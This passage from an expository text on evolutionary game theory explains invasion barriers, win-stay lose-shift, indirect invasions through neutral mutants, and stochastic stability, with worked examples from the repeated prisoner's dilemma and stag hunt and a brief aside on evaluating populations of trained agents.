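Dal Bó and Pujals have a weaker result for strategies that are not symmetric. Suppose that, after any history, two users of the strategy have one defecting while the other cooperates in at most a share c of the remaining rounds, with later rounds counting for less. If the strategy has a uniformly large basin, its average payoff against itself from the start of the game must be at least R − c(T − S). With c at 10%, that minimum is 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. They leave open whether any inefficient strategy of this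 kind has a uniformly large basin.

The bound is useless for tit for tat, because one mistake can lead to endless retaliation, which makes c equal to 100%. The simpler reason tit for tat fails is that it is not the best reply to itself after a mistake, so it cannot keep out a rival that plays the better reply there.

### Why win-stay lose-shift passes

When one of two win-stay lose-shift players defects by mistake, the pair loses only one further round to mutual defection. The same kind of handshake that undermines grim gains very little here. Suppose a rival skips the round of mutual defection and cooperates at once. Over that round and the next, the totals are:

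| Own strategy | Against win-stay lose-shift | Against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 3 |
| Rival that cooperates at once | −1 | 4 |

A lone rival loses 3, while a lone win-stay lose-shift player among such rivals loses only 1. The barrier is therefore 75%, and it does not shrink in longer matches because everyone is cooperating again by the third round.

Rivals can also try to exploit the strategy's cooperation. A player who defects while a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates earns 3, but win-stay lose-shift always defects in the next round, so the rival can then earn at most 0. Two rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned the rival 4, so each such defection lowers its total by at least 1. The win-stay lose-shift player earns −1 and then 0, which is 5 less than it would have earned against another win-stay lose-shift player. With these payoffs, an exploiter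 can therefore impose a loss at most five times as large as its own.

Dal Bó and Pujals prove that a cap of this sort, which they call the cross ratio condition, is enough against every mixture if the strategy also returns to efficient cooperation after every history and any departure from it lowers the deviator's payoff enough. Checking the condition requires comparing the strategy with only one rival at a time. Such comparisons were badly misleading in the game with strategies A, B and C because B and C earned a large bonus from each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, no pair can earn more than two cooperators do, so rivals cannot gain a similar bonus when the established population already cooperates.

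Under the general condition that bounds a basin from the payoff matrix, a strategy recovers from any invasion smaller than 1/M₀, and the cap can be used to bound M₀. A rival that departs from win-stay lose-shift even without mistakes can contribute at most five times its own loss plus the loss itself, or six times in total. Two such rivals together contribute at most twelve times the larger loss, so M₀ is at most 12 and win-stay lose-shift recovers from any invasion below about 8%. Rivals that differ only after mistakes add a term for the round of mutual defection, but Dal Bó and Pujals's theorem still guarantees recovery from invasions below some positive size.

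This guarantee applies to the invaders' total share. A lenient strategy's share may grow for a while because it keeps the payoff it would lose by punishing a defector, as happened with tit for two tats among tit-for-tat players, but the defectors' share falls by more. This doesn't contradict Bendor and Swistak's theorem that no strategy of this type is stable under every learning rule, which covers populations that copy only the best performer and players who never make mistakes. Dal Bó and Pujals assume mistakes, and their results hold for the replicator dynamics and other rules under which strategies that earn more than the average grow and those that earn less shrink.

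### The payoff condition, and what to do when it fails

The theorem on win-stay lose-shift requires 2R > T + P. A player who always defects against this strategy earns T and P in alternate rounds, so two rounds of mutual cooperation must earn a player more than one round of defecting against a cooperator plus one round of mutual defection. Maskin's payoffs meet this condition, since 4 > 3.

Neither Axelrod's tournament payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) nor the payoffs used earlier (4, 3, 2 and 1) satisfy the condition, because 2R and T + P both equal 6 in each case. A defector gains one round before being punished, so a player who values later rounds even slightly less does better by defecting, and win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium.

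Dal Bó and Pujals prove that in every prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation beats taking turns to defect, a trigger strategy with a long enough punishment has a uniformly large basin. These strategies start by cooperating and respond to any departure from the rule with n rounds of defection. Cooperating too early also counts as a departure and restarts the punishment. For very patient players, defecting once lowers a player's total payoff if (n + 1)R > T + nP. With Axelrod's payoffs and n = 2, the two sides are 9 and 7.

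To keep a large basin against every mix of rivals, a strategy must punish defection for long enough to make it unprofitable, but must eventually stop. Grim fails because it never stops punishing, and win-stay lose-shift fails with Axelrod's payoffs because it punishes for only one round, which is too short.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The sharp division between passing and failing strategies appears only as players approach perfect patience and accuracy. This table gives some barriers for shorter matches, with Maskin's payoffs and mistakes too rare to matter. Grim against the forgiving rival has the same barrier as always defect against grim.

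| Average number of rounds | Always defect against grim | Win-stay lose-shift against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 50% |

By these figures, win-stay lose-shift is the weaker convention in matches of two or three rounds. Always defect can repel a small invasion by grim even at ten rounds. An analyst who knows how long the agents interact would learn more from barriers calculated at that length than from which strategies pass in the limit.

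The proof also requires the chance of a mistake on any move to be much smaller than the chance that the match ends after any round. For win-stay lose-shift with Maskin's payoffs and matches of a hundred rounds, the proof's bound allows roughly one mistake in four million moves. The strategy may well tolerate more mistakes in practice, since the bound is only a sufficient condition, but the theorem does not cover agents that misread or misplay one move in a hundred.

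A strategy that survives a single invasion also may not prevail when new strategies keep arriving. Dal Bó and Pujals note that a large basin is necessary but not sufficient for stochastic stability, which means that the population still spends a positive share of its time at a strategy as mutation becomes very rare. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated more frequent mutation, at a rate of 1%, in populations of 1,000 agents playing infinitely repeated games. When agents could use only the sixteen nearly deterministic rules that remember one round, populations stayed well short of the full payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, even though win-stay lose-shift was among those rules. Populations reached the full payoff when mutants could also cooperate with intermediate probabilities, or when the rules could remember two rounds.

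People rarely choose win-stay lose-shift either. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) asked laboratory subjects to design strategies that would play in their place. Most of the strategies they chose were always defect, tit for tat or grim, none of which has a uniformly large basin. In an earlier version of the study, Dal Bó and Fréchette described win-stay lose-shift as "not prevalent".

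These choices do not contradict the theorem, which concerns a strategy that nearly everyone already uses. Laboratory subjects arrive with their own ideas about how to play, so no strategy starts out that common. Dal Bó and Pujals propose a more direct test, in which win-stay lose-shift is already very common and the experimenter observes whether it survives an invasion.

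## How can variants that cost nothing lead to the collapse of cooperation?

The theorem on uniformly large basins assumes that players sometimes make mistakes. If nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn the same payoff as tit-for-tat players and can spread among them by chance. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, defectors can invade a population that would have repelled them earlier (an indirect invasion).

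### From tit for tat to always defect

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen, describes this route out of cooperation. With the payoffs from the paper's simulations (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and a continuation probability of 0.75, matches last four rounds on average, and the expected totals are:

| Own strategy | Against tit for tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
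|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Always defect | 7 | 16 | 4 |

Tit for tat looks very secure when always defect is its only rival. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 5 less than they do, while a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns only 1 less than they do. Tit for tat can therefore drive out any share of defectors below five sixths, and its basin size is also 83%.

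Suppose that a share a of the population always cooperates and the rest play tit for tat. Everyone earns 12, whatever a is. A lone defector earns 16a + 7(1 − a), or 7 + 9a, so it earns more than the others when over 5/9 of the population (about 56%) always cooperates.

Under the replicator dynamics, a few defectors who enter just above that point will not take over. They hurt the unconditional cooperators most, whose share falls relative to tit for tat, and they soon run short of players to exploit. If x is the share of tit for tat and z the share of defectors, the payoffs in the table imply that x changes at the rate xz(6x − 1). So while any defectors are present, tit for tat grows if it has more than a sixth of the population and shrinks if it has less.

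For example, suppose 75% of the population always cooperates and the rest plays tit for tat. If a few defectors enter, they grow to about 38% of the population and then die out. This leaves about 82% playing tit for tat and 18% always cooperating, so the failed invasion has removed most of the unconditional cooperators that the defectors exploited. If 90% always cooperate at the start, tit for tat begins below one sixth of the population and the defectors take over.

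Unconditional cooperators can become that common through drift, the chance changes that occur in a finite population when some agents leave more copies than others by luck. The replicator equation does not include drift, so under it strategies with equal payoffs keep their relative shares. A single neutral mutant has a probability of roughly 1/k of spreading to k agents before its copies die out. In a population of 512, the chance of passing the 5/9 threshold is therefore about 1 in 285, and the chance of passing five sixths is about 1 in 427.

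Any one neutral mutant is unlikely to take over, but new ones keep arriving. A population twice as large produces twice as many mutants, each with half the chance of replacing everyone else, so neutral replacements happen equally often at any population size. Direct invasion by defectors, however, becomes rapidly less likely as the population grows, because defectors would have to reach 83% of the population while selection acts against them.

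### From always defect to cooperation

Indirect invasions can also end defection. Suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner's previous move, is a neutral mutant among players who always defect. If its share rises through drift, a strategy that García and van Veelen call cooperate-tit-for-tat can invade. This strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner's previous move. The second cooperative move avoids the endless retaliation that occurs between ordinary tit for tat and the suspicious version.

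| Own strategy | Against always defect | Against suspicious tit for tat | Against cooperate-tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 4 | 4 | 9.25 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Cooperate-tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 9 | 12 |

If a share s of players use suspicious tit for tat and the rest always defect, a lone cooperate-tit-for-tat player earns 2.25 + 6.75s. This exceeds 4 when s is above 7/27, or about 26%.

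The invasion reinforces itself because suspicious tit for tat, the strategy that let the newcomers in, earns 13 against them, while always defect earns 9.25. Under the replicator dynamics, always defect disappears and the population settles at five sixths cooperate-tit-for-tat and one sixth suspicious tit for tat, with an average payoff of 11.5 out of a possible 12.

The thresholds alone suggest that defection should be easier to leave than cooperation, but they don't account for how often mutation produces the strategies needed to leave either one. A tit-for-tat player becomes an unconditional cooperator by losing its response to defection, whereas a defector has to acquire a response to cooperation to become a suspicious tit-for-tat player.

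### Robustness against indirect invasions

Neutral stability does not distinguish harmless neutral mutants from those that let an invader in. Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, introduced a stricter test that does. With u(X, Y) again standing for the payoff to X against Y, two definitions are needed:

- Y is a neutral mutant of X if u(Y, X) = u(X, X) and u(Y, Y) = u(X, Y).
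- Y outperforms X if u(Y, X) > u(X, X), or if those two are equal and u(Y, Y) > u(X, Y).

A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no mutant outperforms it and no chain of mutants, each neutral to the one before, leads from it to a strategy that some mutant outperforms. The first condition alone is neutral stability. Tit for tat fails the second condition after one step, because always cooperate is its neutral mutant and always defect outperforms always cooperate.

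Narang and Shaiju's *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games* places the concept between an ESS and a neutrally stable strategy. A stag hunt that lists Stag twice under different names shows the difference. Neither version of Stag is an ESS, because each is a neutral mutant of the other, but both are robust, because hare hunters do equally badly against either. The population can drift between the two versions without becoming more vulnerable. Van Veelen proved that a robust strategy and its neutral mutants, including those reached through chains of neutral mutants, form an evolutionarily stable set. Under the replicator dynamics, populations that start near such a set stay near it and move towards it.

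García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that when the continuation probability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is high enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give some other mutant an advantage. The result also covers populations that mix finitely many strategies.

If a strategy does not randomise and cooperates with itself at least once, it is simple to construct a neutral mutant that defectors can exploit. The mutant makes the same sequence of moves that two users of the strategy would make together, whatever its partner does. It is neutral because nobody in the population ever departs from that sequence. A player who always defects can then exploit every cooperative move the mutant makes without provoking any response. For tit for tat, the mutant is always cooperate.

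The path in the other direction, from a strategy that never cooperates with itself to cooperation, depends on the continuation probability δ. With the payoffs above, the path through suspicious tit for tat exists only if δ is greater than one third, which means that matches last more than 1.5 rounds on average. In shorter matches, the gains from later cooperation cannot make up for the newcomer's loss in the first round.

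### Do simulated populations take these paths?

A path can exist but be too hard for any population to find, so García and van Veelen simulated populations that could in principle reach an enormous range of strategies. Each agent was a finite automaton, a machine with internal states. Each state specifies a move and the next state for each move the partner might make. Tit for tat needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects, while always cooperate and always defect need one each.

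Strategies in the simulations could have any number of states. A mutation could add a state, delete one, change the move in a state, or redirect a transition between states. Redirecting one transition turns tit for tat into always cooperate, and changing the move in the one state still in use then produces always defect. Two small mutations are enough to end the cooperative convention, provided the first one spreads.

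The populations had 512 or 1,024 agents, usually all defectors at the start. In each generation, the agents met in random pairs for one match, with the payoffs and continuation probability above. The program then chose a parent for each member of the next generation independently, with probability proportional to the parent's payoff. Each new agent mutated with probability 1 in 10,000, so a mutant appeared about once every twenty generations in the smaller population and once every ten in the larger.

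Because mutants constantly appear and disappear, García and van Veelen needed a rule for deciding when a population had left a convention. They ranked the strategies by frequency and recorded the smallest number that together made up at least 90% of the population. A population with 65% of one strategy, 30% of another and 5% of a third therefore counts as a mixture of two. With a threshold close to 100%, every passing mutant would have counted as a departure, and with one as low as 50%, some mixtures would have counted as a single strategy.

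A second program checked whether a strategy was a Nash equilibrium by comparing the highest payoff any strategy could earn against it with the payoff it earned against itself. The check works only when one strategy makes up the whole population, so it gives a lower bound on the time spent in equilibrium. Even so, large populations were at a Nash equilibrium almost all the time.

An exit counted as an indirect invasion if one or more neutral mutants took over before a mutant with an advantage did. If a mutant with a disadvantage took over by luck, the exit went into a separate category. Several neutral replacements followed by a final invasion counted as one indirect invasion, so long sequences did not inflate the total.

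García and van Veelen (2016) used this method and attributed more than 80% of transitions to indirect invasions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection, more smoothly with 1,024 agents than with 512.

Some earlier simulations ended too soon to have shown the collapse. In David Fogel's 1993 study, which also used automata, cooperation emerged from defection, but most runs lasted 200 generations. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations, and cycles did appear.

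García and van Veelen conclude that no equilibrium is fundamentally more stable than any other, and that how agents explore new strategies matters more than how sophisticated their strategies are. The theorem supports the point about sophistication well, since it places no limit on a strategy's memory or computing power. The claim about equal stability goes too far if it means that all equilibria last equally long. They all fail the same yes-or-no test, but some need much more drift than others before an invader can enter.

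Even without a permanent winner, some outcomes are more likely than others. In *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), an earlier version of their work, García and van Veelen expected populations to be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that mutation tends to have an asymmetric effect in simulations, favouring cooperation.

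### Mutants that are almost neutral

Ties also disappear if simpler strategies have an advantage, as Volij assumed. Van Veelen and Garcia (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, subtracted a small amount from each automaton's payoff for every state it has. Always defect, which needs only one state, then becomes an ESS. Its invasion barrier against any single rival stays above a fixed minimum, however small the deduction. With the payoffs and continuation probability used here, that minimum is one sixth.

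In simulations with a low fee, populations left defection and visited strategies with various levels of cooperation, although that barrier should make defection the most stable convention. As the fee fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.001 per state, average cooperation rose towards its level with no fee.

An invasion barrier measures how far a mutant has to spread, but not how strongly selection opposes it on the way. Suspicious tit for tat needs one more state than always defect. If the fee is 0.1, it earns 0.8 a round among defectors who earn 0.9, a disadvantage of 11%. If the fee is 0.001, the disadvantage is only about 0.1%. A common rule of thumb in population genetics is that selection reliably outweighs chance only when a mutant's proportional disadvantage is well above 1/N, where N is the population size. For 512 agents, 1/N is about 0.2%, so with the smaller fee the suspicious strategy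 drifts almost as if it were neutral.

Small disadvantages matter more in larger populations. When van Veelen and Garcia held the fee at 0.01 and the continuation probability at 0.85, cooperation declined as the population grew, because it became harder for the population to move out of defection through almost neutral variants.

### Why win-stay lose-shift passes one test and fails the other

With these payoffs, 2R is greater than T + P, so win-stay lose-shift has a uniformly large basin by Dal Bó and Pujals's theorem. García and van Veelen's theorem implies there is a path out of it. The results are compatible because players make mistakes in only one of the models.

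Without mistakes, an unconditional cooperator is neutral among win-stay lose-shift players, just as it is among tit-for-tat players. Win-stay lose-shift is more vulnerable to defectors than tit for tat, because it returns to cooperation every second round against a persistent defector. A defector earns about 10.9 against it, compared with 7 against tit for tat. Defectors therefore earn more than the other players once 22% of the population cooperates unconditionally, and under the replicator dynamics a few defectors take over if that share is above a third.

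Mistakes change this by making the unused part of the strategy matter. After an accidental defection, two win-stay lose-shift players each earn an expected 7.5 over the rest of the match. An unconditional cooperator matched with a win-stay lose-shift player earns nothing for the rest of the match, whichever of them made the mistake, because its partner keeps defecting. With one mistake in every thousand moves, a rare unconditional cooperator loses about 0.06 per match on average, or 0.5% of its payoff. The share of unconditional cooperators therefore tends to fall, which usually prevents defection from spreading.

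The models also differ in population size. Dal Bó and Pujals use the replicator dynamics, which describe a population so large that even a tiny disadvantage eventually eliminates a mutant. García and van Veelen's populations are finite. Among 1,000 agents, a disadvantage of 0.5% is about five times 1/N, so selection would usually outweigh drift. With one mistake in a million moves, the disadvantage is 0.0005%, and unconditional cooperators would drift almost as if nobody ever made a mistake.

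Making mistakes rarer therefore does not change the guaranteed size of the basin, but it weakens the force that returns a population to the convention. Van Veelen and Garcia argue that the behaviour of a finite population changes continuously as complexity costs go to zero, and the same reasoning should apply to mistakes. If so, a strategy with a uniformly large basin could still fall to indirect invasions in a finite population whose members almost never make mistakes. Lindgren's simulations produced cycles even when players occasionally made mistakes, so mistakes alone do not guarantee lasting cooperation.

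### Behaviour that tests do not exercise

Trained agents may be vulnerable in a similar way, although this is an inference from the models, not an experimental finding. Suppose an operator evaluates a group of reliably cooperative agents only by how well they do with one another. If retraining removes an agent's tendency to retaliate, its score stays at 12 a match. The change could spread to more than half of the group without lowering measured performance, and the operator would see the loss only when a defector arrived and did well.

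Deliberately exposing agents to defection would have the same effect as mistakes in Dal Bó and Pujals's model. If 5% of an agent's test matches were against a partner that always defects, a tit-for-tat agent would average 11.55 and an unconditional cooperator 11.40. In a population of a thousand, selection could act on that 1.3% gap, provided the operator runs enough matches to measure it and uses the scores to decide which agents to keep or copy.

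## Where does a population spend its time when mutation never stops?

Indirect invasions start with neutral mutants, but a population can lose any convention, even a strict equilibrium, if enough agents change their behaviour at once. When every agent has some chance of mutating in every period, there is always a small chance that enough will mutate together to move the population into another convention's basin of attraction. Sandholm and Staudigl (2014) point out in *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I* that such transitions are inevitable over a long enough time, though some occur far more readily than others.

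When mutation never stops, no convention is permanent. One can still predict a convention's long-run share, which is the fraction of time the population spends there. For a given mutation rate, this share does not depend on where the population started, because the population eventually visits every state.

### Counting mutations

In 1990, Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young proposed studying the long-run share of time a population spends at each convention as mutation becomes very rare. A convention is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as the mutation rate goes to zero. When a game has several strict equilibria, usually only one is stochastically stable. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Young, showed how to find it by counting mutations.

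Suppose 100 agents play the stag hunt. In each period they all adopt whichever strategy earns more against the current population, and then each agent independently switches to the other strategy with probability 0.1. In an all-Stag population, about ten agents switch in a typical period. That leaves 90% playing Stag, well above the turning point of 75%, so the ten switch back. The population leaves Stag only if at least 26 agents switch in the same period, which has a probability of about 4 in a million. Leaving Hare takes at least 76 simultaneous switches, which has a probability of about 7 in 10⁵⁵.

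All-Stag therefore lasts about 240,000 periods on average, and all-Hare about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. All-Stag's long-run share of the time is roughly the first number divided by the second, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The population spends practically all its time hunting hare, although everyone would earn more if they all hunted stag.

Rarer mutation makes the imbalance greater. For a small mutation rate ε, the chance of leaving Stag is roughly proportional to ε²⁶ and the chance of leaving Hare to ε⁷⁶. Stag's share of the time therefore shrinks in proportion to ε⁵⁰, which makes Hare the only stochastically stable convention.

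With two strategies, the convention with the larger basin is also harder to leave, so the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that this link holds under fairly broad assumptions about how agents learn. Stochastic stability can favour cooperation. If hunting stag together paid more than 6, Stag's turning point would be below one half and all-Stag would be stochastically stable. Grim is likewise stochastically stable against always defect when matches are long enough to make it risk dominant.

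### Radius and coradius

With more than two conventions, a population can take several routes from one to another. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, introduced two measures that make the counting easier. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains them as follows:

- The **radius** of a convention is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin.
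- The **coradius** is the number of mutations needed to reach the convention from the state where reaching it is hardest, by the cheapest route from there.

If a convention's radius is greater than its coradius, it is the only stochastically stable one. In the stag hunt with 100 agents, Hare easily meets this condition, with a radius of 76 and a coradius of 26. The expected time to reach such a convention from any other state grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius, or (1/ε)^26 for Hare.

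The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can miss the right answer when a population can move in stages. Suppose there are three conventions, X, Y and Z, and that moving between them takes at least this many simultaneous mutations:

| From | To X | To Y | To Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | – | 2 |
| Z | 6 | 3 | – |

Z has a radius of 3, since three mutations are enough to reach Y. Its coradius is 4, because getting from X to Z takes four mutations, either all at once or two at a time with a stop at Y. The radius is smaller than the coradius, so the test is inconclusive.

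But the direct route from X to Z takes much longer than the route through Y. If k simultaneous mutations have a probability of 0.01 to the power k, a direct jump happens about once in 100 million periods, while moving from X to Y takes about 10,000 periods and from Y to Z about 10,000 more. The population can stay at Y until the next two mutations coincide. Ellison's illustration, which Weidenholzer retells, is a mouse that evolves into a bat. The wing does not have to appear in a single step if a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive.

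The modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of every convention where the population can stop on the way. Y's radius is 2, so the trip from X to Z counts as 4 − 2 = 2. Z's modified coradius is 2, less than its radius of 3, so Z is stochastically stable. At the assumed probabilities, the population spends about 99% of its time at Z, 1% at Y and 0.01% at X.

A slower method always works. It finds, for each convention, the set of moves that leads there from every other convention with the fewest mutations in total. The total is 4 for Z (X to Y, then Y to Z), 5 for Y and 6 for X, so Z, which has the lowest total, prevails. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) uses this method to find when learners with different attitudes to risk will spend nearly all their time in a polarised state. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning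 and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) applies Ellison's test to similar learners.

Evolution by small steps may also explain how a cooperative convention can disappear and return. *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (Levin and Loch-Temzelides, 2025) models plants that supply carbon to soil fungi in exchange for nutrients. Plants benefit from the partnership only if enough of them take part. Between a lower and an upper threshold of participation, plants do equally well with and without it, so any level of participation in that range can persist. Mutations can therefore carry the population across the range one plant at a time. In the model, the plants abandon and re-establish the partnership many times but can maintain it most of the time, and they usually pass through partial participation when they switch. This fits an evolutionary reconstruction of about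 3,000 species of seed plants, in which direct switches between full partnership and none were rare. The fit is only suggestive, because the model assumes the neutral range that makes gradual change easy.

### Distance to the edge, not volume

Like the invasion barrier, the radius is a distance rather than a volume, so with three or more strategies, the convention with the smaller basin can be the stochastically stable one.

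Suppose hunting stag together pays 6.25, while hunting hares or rabbits always pays 3. Stag hunting then pays best when more than 48% of the population hunt stag. With 100 agents, leaving Stag takes 53 mutations, and reaching it from a population that hunts only hares and rabbits takes 49. Stag is therefore stochastically stable. But if all combinations of the shares of stag, hare and rabbit hunters are equally likely, Stag's basin size is only 0.52², or 27%. Removing rabbits would raise it to 52% without changing the mutation counts.

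The number of mutations needed to move from one convention to the other depends on the learning rule, just as basin volume does. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and everyone then copies the agent with the highest payoff in that round. With the original stag hunt payoffs, two stag hunters in a population of hare hunters can change the convention if they happen to meet, because they earn 4 and everybody copies them. Leaving Stag takes at least 50 mutations in a population of 100, because even a single pair of stag hunters that meets still earns the highest payoff, so Stag now prevails. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo proved a general result of this kind for imitators who meet at random. Weidenholzer's explanation is that avoiding risk no longer matters much under such imitation.

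The distance also depends on which mutants can occur, including mutants that no agent would ever choose to imitate. Weidenholzer illustrates this point, which comes from Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong, with a game like the following:

| Own strategy | Other is Safe | Other is Bold | Other is Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 2 | −800 |
| Bold | 0 | 4 | −400 |
| Harmful | −1,200 | −1,200 | −1,200 |

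If only Safe and Bold are available, leaving all-Safe takes 61 mutations in a population of 100 and leaving all-Bold takes 41, so Safe prevails. If a third strategy, Harmful, is also available, one agent in an all-Safe population can switch to it by mistake. Safe players then average about −5, while an agent who switched to Bold would average about −4, so all the others switch to Bold, and the mutant does too once it corrects its mistake. Leaving all-Safe therefore takes only one mutation, while leaving all-Bold still takes 41, so Bold prevails. Working out a radius thus requires knowing which strategies are available, including those that perform badly.

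Counting mutations also assumes that all of them are about equally likely. If agents make mistakes less often when they would lose more, the difficulty of leaving a convention depends on both the number of mutants needed and how much each one loses. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) extends the radius to include these losses. In the stag hunt, the loss from switching falls steadily from 1 to 0 on the way out of Stag, and from 3 to 0 on the way out of Hare. Multiplying the average loss by the distance gives 0.5 × 25% for Stag and 1.5 × 75% for Hare, so Hare's advantage grows from three to one to nine to one. In other games the adjustment can reverse the outcome, because a smaller basin may be "deeper" (Norman, 2003, *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*).

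### Can a single mutant take over?

Mutation counting assumes that learning quickly removes a small group of mutants. When payoffs have only a weak effect on who gets copied, a single mutant's strategy can spread through a finite population by luck, even if it starts at a disadvantage. The probability that it eventually replaces all the others is its fixation probability. A neutral mutant in a population of N agents has a fixation probability of 1/N, so selection favours a mutant's takeover if its fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

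Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg used this comparison in their 2004 paper, *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. In their model, one agent at a time produces a new agent, which replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. An agent's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × (average payoff), where w measures how much the game affects fitness. A strategy is evolutionarily stable in a population of N if a single mutant has lower fitness than the other agents and a fixation probability below 1/N.

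In a large population with two strict equilibria and a very small selection intensity w, selection favours a mutant strategy's takeover if the strategy starts to earn more than the established one at a population share below one third. Hare starts to earn more than Stag once 25% of the population hunts hare. A single hare hunter among stag hunters is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be, even though All-Stag is an ESS in the usual sense.

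The figure of one third comes from averaging the mutants' payoff advantage over every stage of a takeover, from one mutant to N − 1. Under weak selection, each stage is weighted in proportion to the number of agents still using the old strategy. Early stages count for more because many mutant lines die out before reaching the later ones. With these weights, the average share of mutants is one third. Because the payoff advantage changes linearly with the share of mutants, its weighted average equals its value at one third. When a third of the population hunts hare, stag hunters average 2.67 and hare hunters earn 3.

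For 100 agents and w = 0.01, the model's formula gives a single hare hunter among stag hunters a 1.14% chance of taking over, and a single stag hunter among hare hunters a 0.42% chance. A neutral mutant has a 1% chance. If mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, the population spends about 73% of its time at all-Hare and 27% at all-Stag. Stag's share is much larger than in the mutation-counting model, where it was practically zero, because weak selection lets chance move the population in both directions.

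These long-run shares depend on how the two fixation probabilities compare with each other rather than with 1/N. Every stage of the path counts equally in that comparison, so the deciding population fraction is one half instead of one third. Under weak selection in a large population, the risk-dominant convention again has the larger long-run share.

The one-third rule no longer holds when selection is stronger. In this stag hunt, a single hare hunter's chance of taking over falls below 1% once w exceeds about 0.09, and is 0.13% at w = 1. But at w = 1 a lone stag hunter among hare hunters has a fitness of zero and can't take over, so Hare still has the advantage. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* notes that results of this type can also depend on how small w is relative to the population size.

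Selection can also favour cooperation by the same test. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments and weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a large population of defectors if matches last more than 3 rounds. Matches must last more than 6.75 rounds in a population of four agents and more than 10.5 in a population of three, because a cooperator in a very small population helps a large fraction of its competitors. If the strength of selection (w) stays fixed while the population grows, selection against the first few tit-for-tat players eventually becomes too strong, so tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size.

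### Are the waiting times too long to matter?

A prediction about the long run is of little use if the long run never comes. In the stag hunt with a mutation rate of 10%, the time it takes a population to leave Stag rises steeply with its size:

| Agents | Simultaneous switches needed | Chance per period | Average wait in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 14 |
| 100 | 26 | 4 in a million | 240,000 |
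| 1,000 | 251 | 1 in 10⁴² | 10⁴² |

Lowering the mutation rate also lengthens the wait. With 100 agents and a rate of 1%, the wait is about 3 × 10²⁸ periods, which at one period per second is far longer than the age of the universe. Yet the theorems on stochastic stability describe what happens as the rate goes to zero.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob raised this problem themselves, using the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider it inefficient, but it has so many users that independent changes of habit are very unlikely to replace it. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, history largely determines what people do. For such populations, the starting basin is a better guide to their behavior than stochastic stability.

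Ellison replied that people often deal with only a few neighbours. Suppose 100 agents stand in a circle, each plays the stag hunt with the agents on either side, and they revise their choices one at a time. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour averages 2 and would earn 3 by switching. If one agent switches to Hare by mistake, the chance that a neighbour revises before the first agent does, and joins it, is two in three. Two hare hunters side by side then have no reason to go back, and hare hunting spreads around the circle. With a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the first mutation that spreads this way takes about 15 periods to occur on average. Undoing the change would take at least 50 mutations, because they would have to break up every pair of neighbouring hare hunters.

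The wait for a successful start no longer grows with the population, because the number of mutations needed depends only on the size of a neighbourhood. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* explains the spread of innovations from local footholds in the same way, and finds that experiments on networks are consistent with this explanation. This speed helps the risk-dominant convention, whether or not that convention is the better one. If hunting stag together paid 6.25, one stag-hunting neighbour would be enough to make Stag the better choice, and cooperation would spread around the circle instead.

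Neighbourhoods had a similar effect in an experiment with people. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player game with one payoff-dominant and one risk-dominant equilibrium. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while subjects who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

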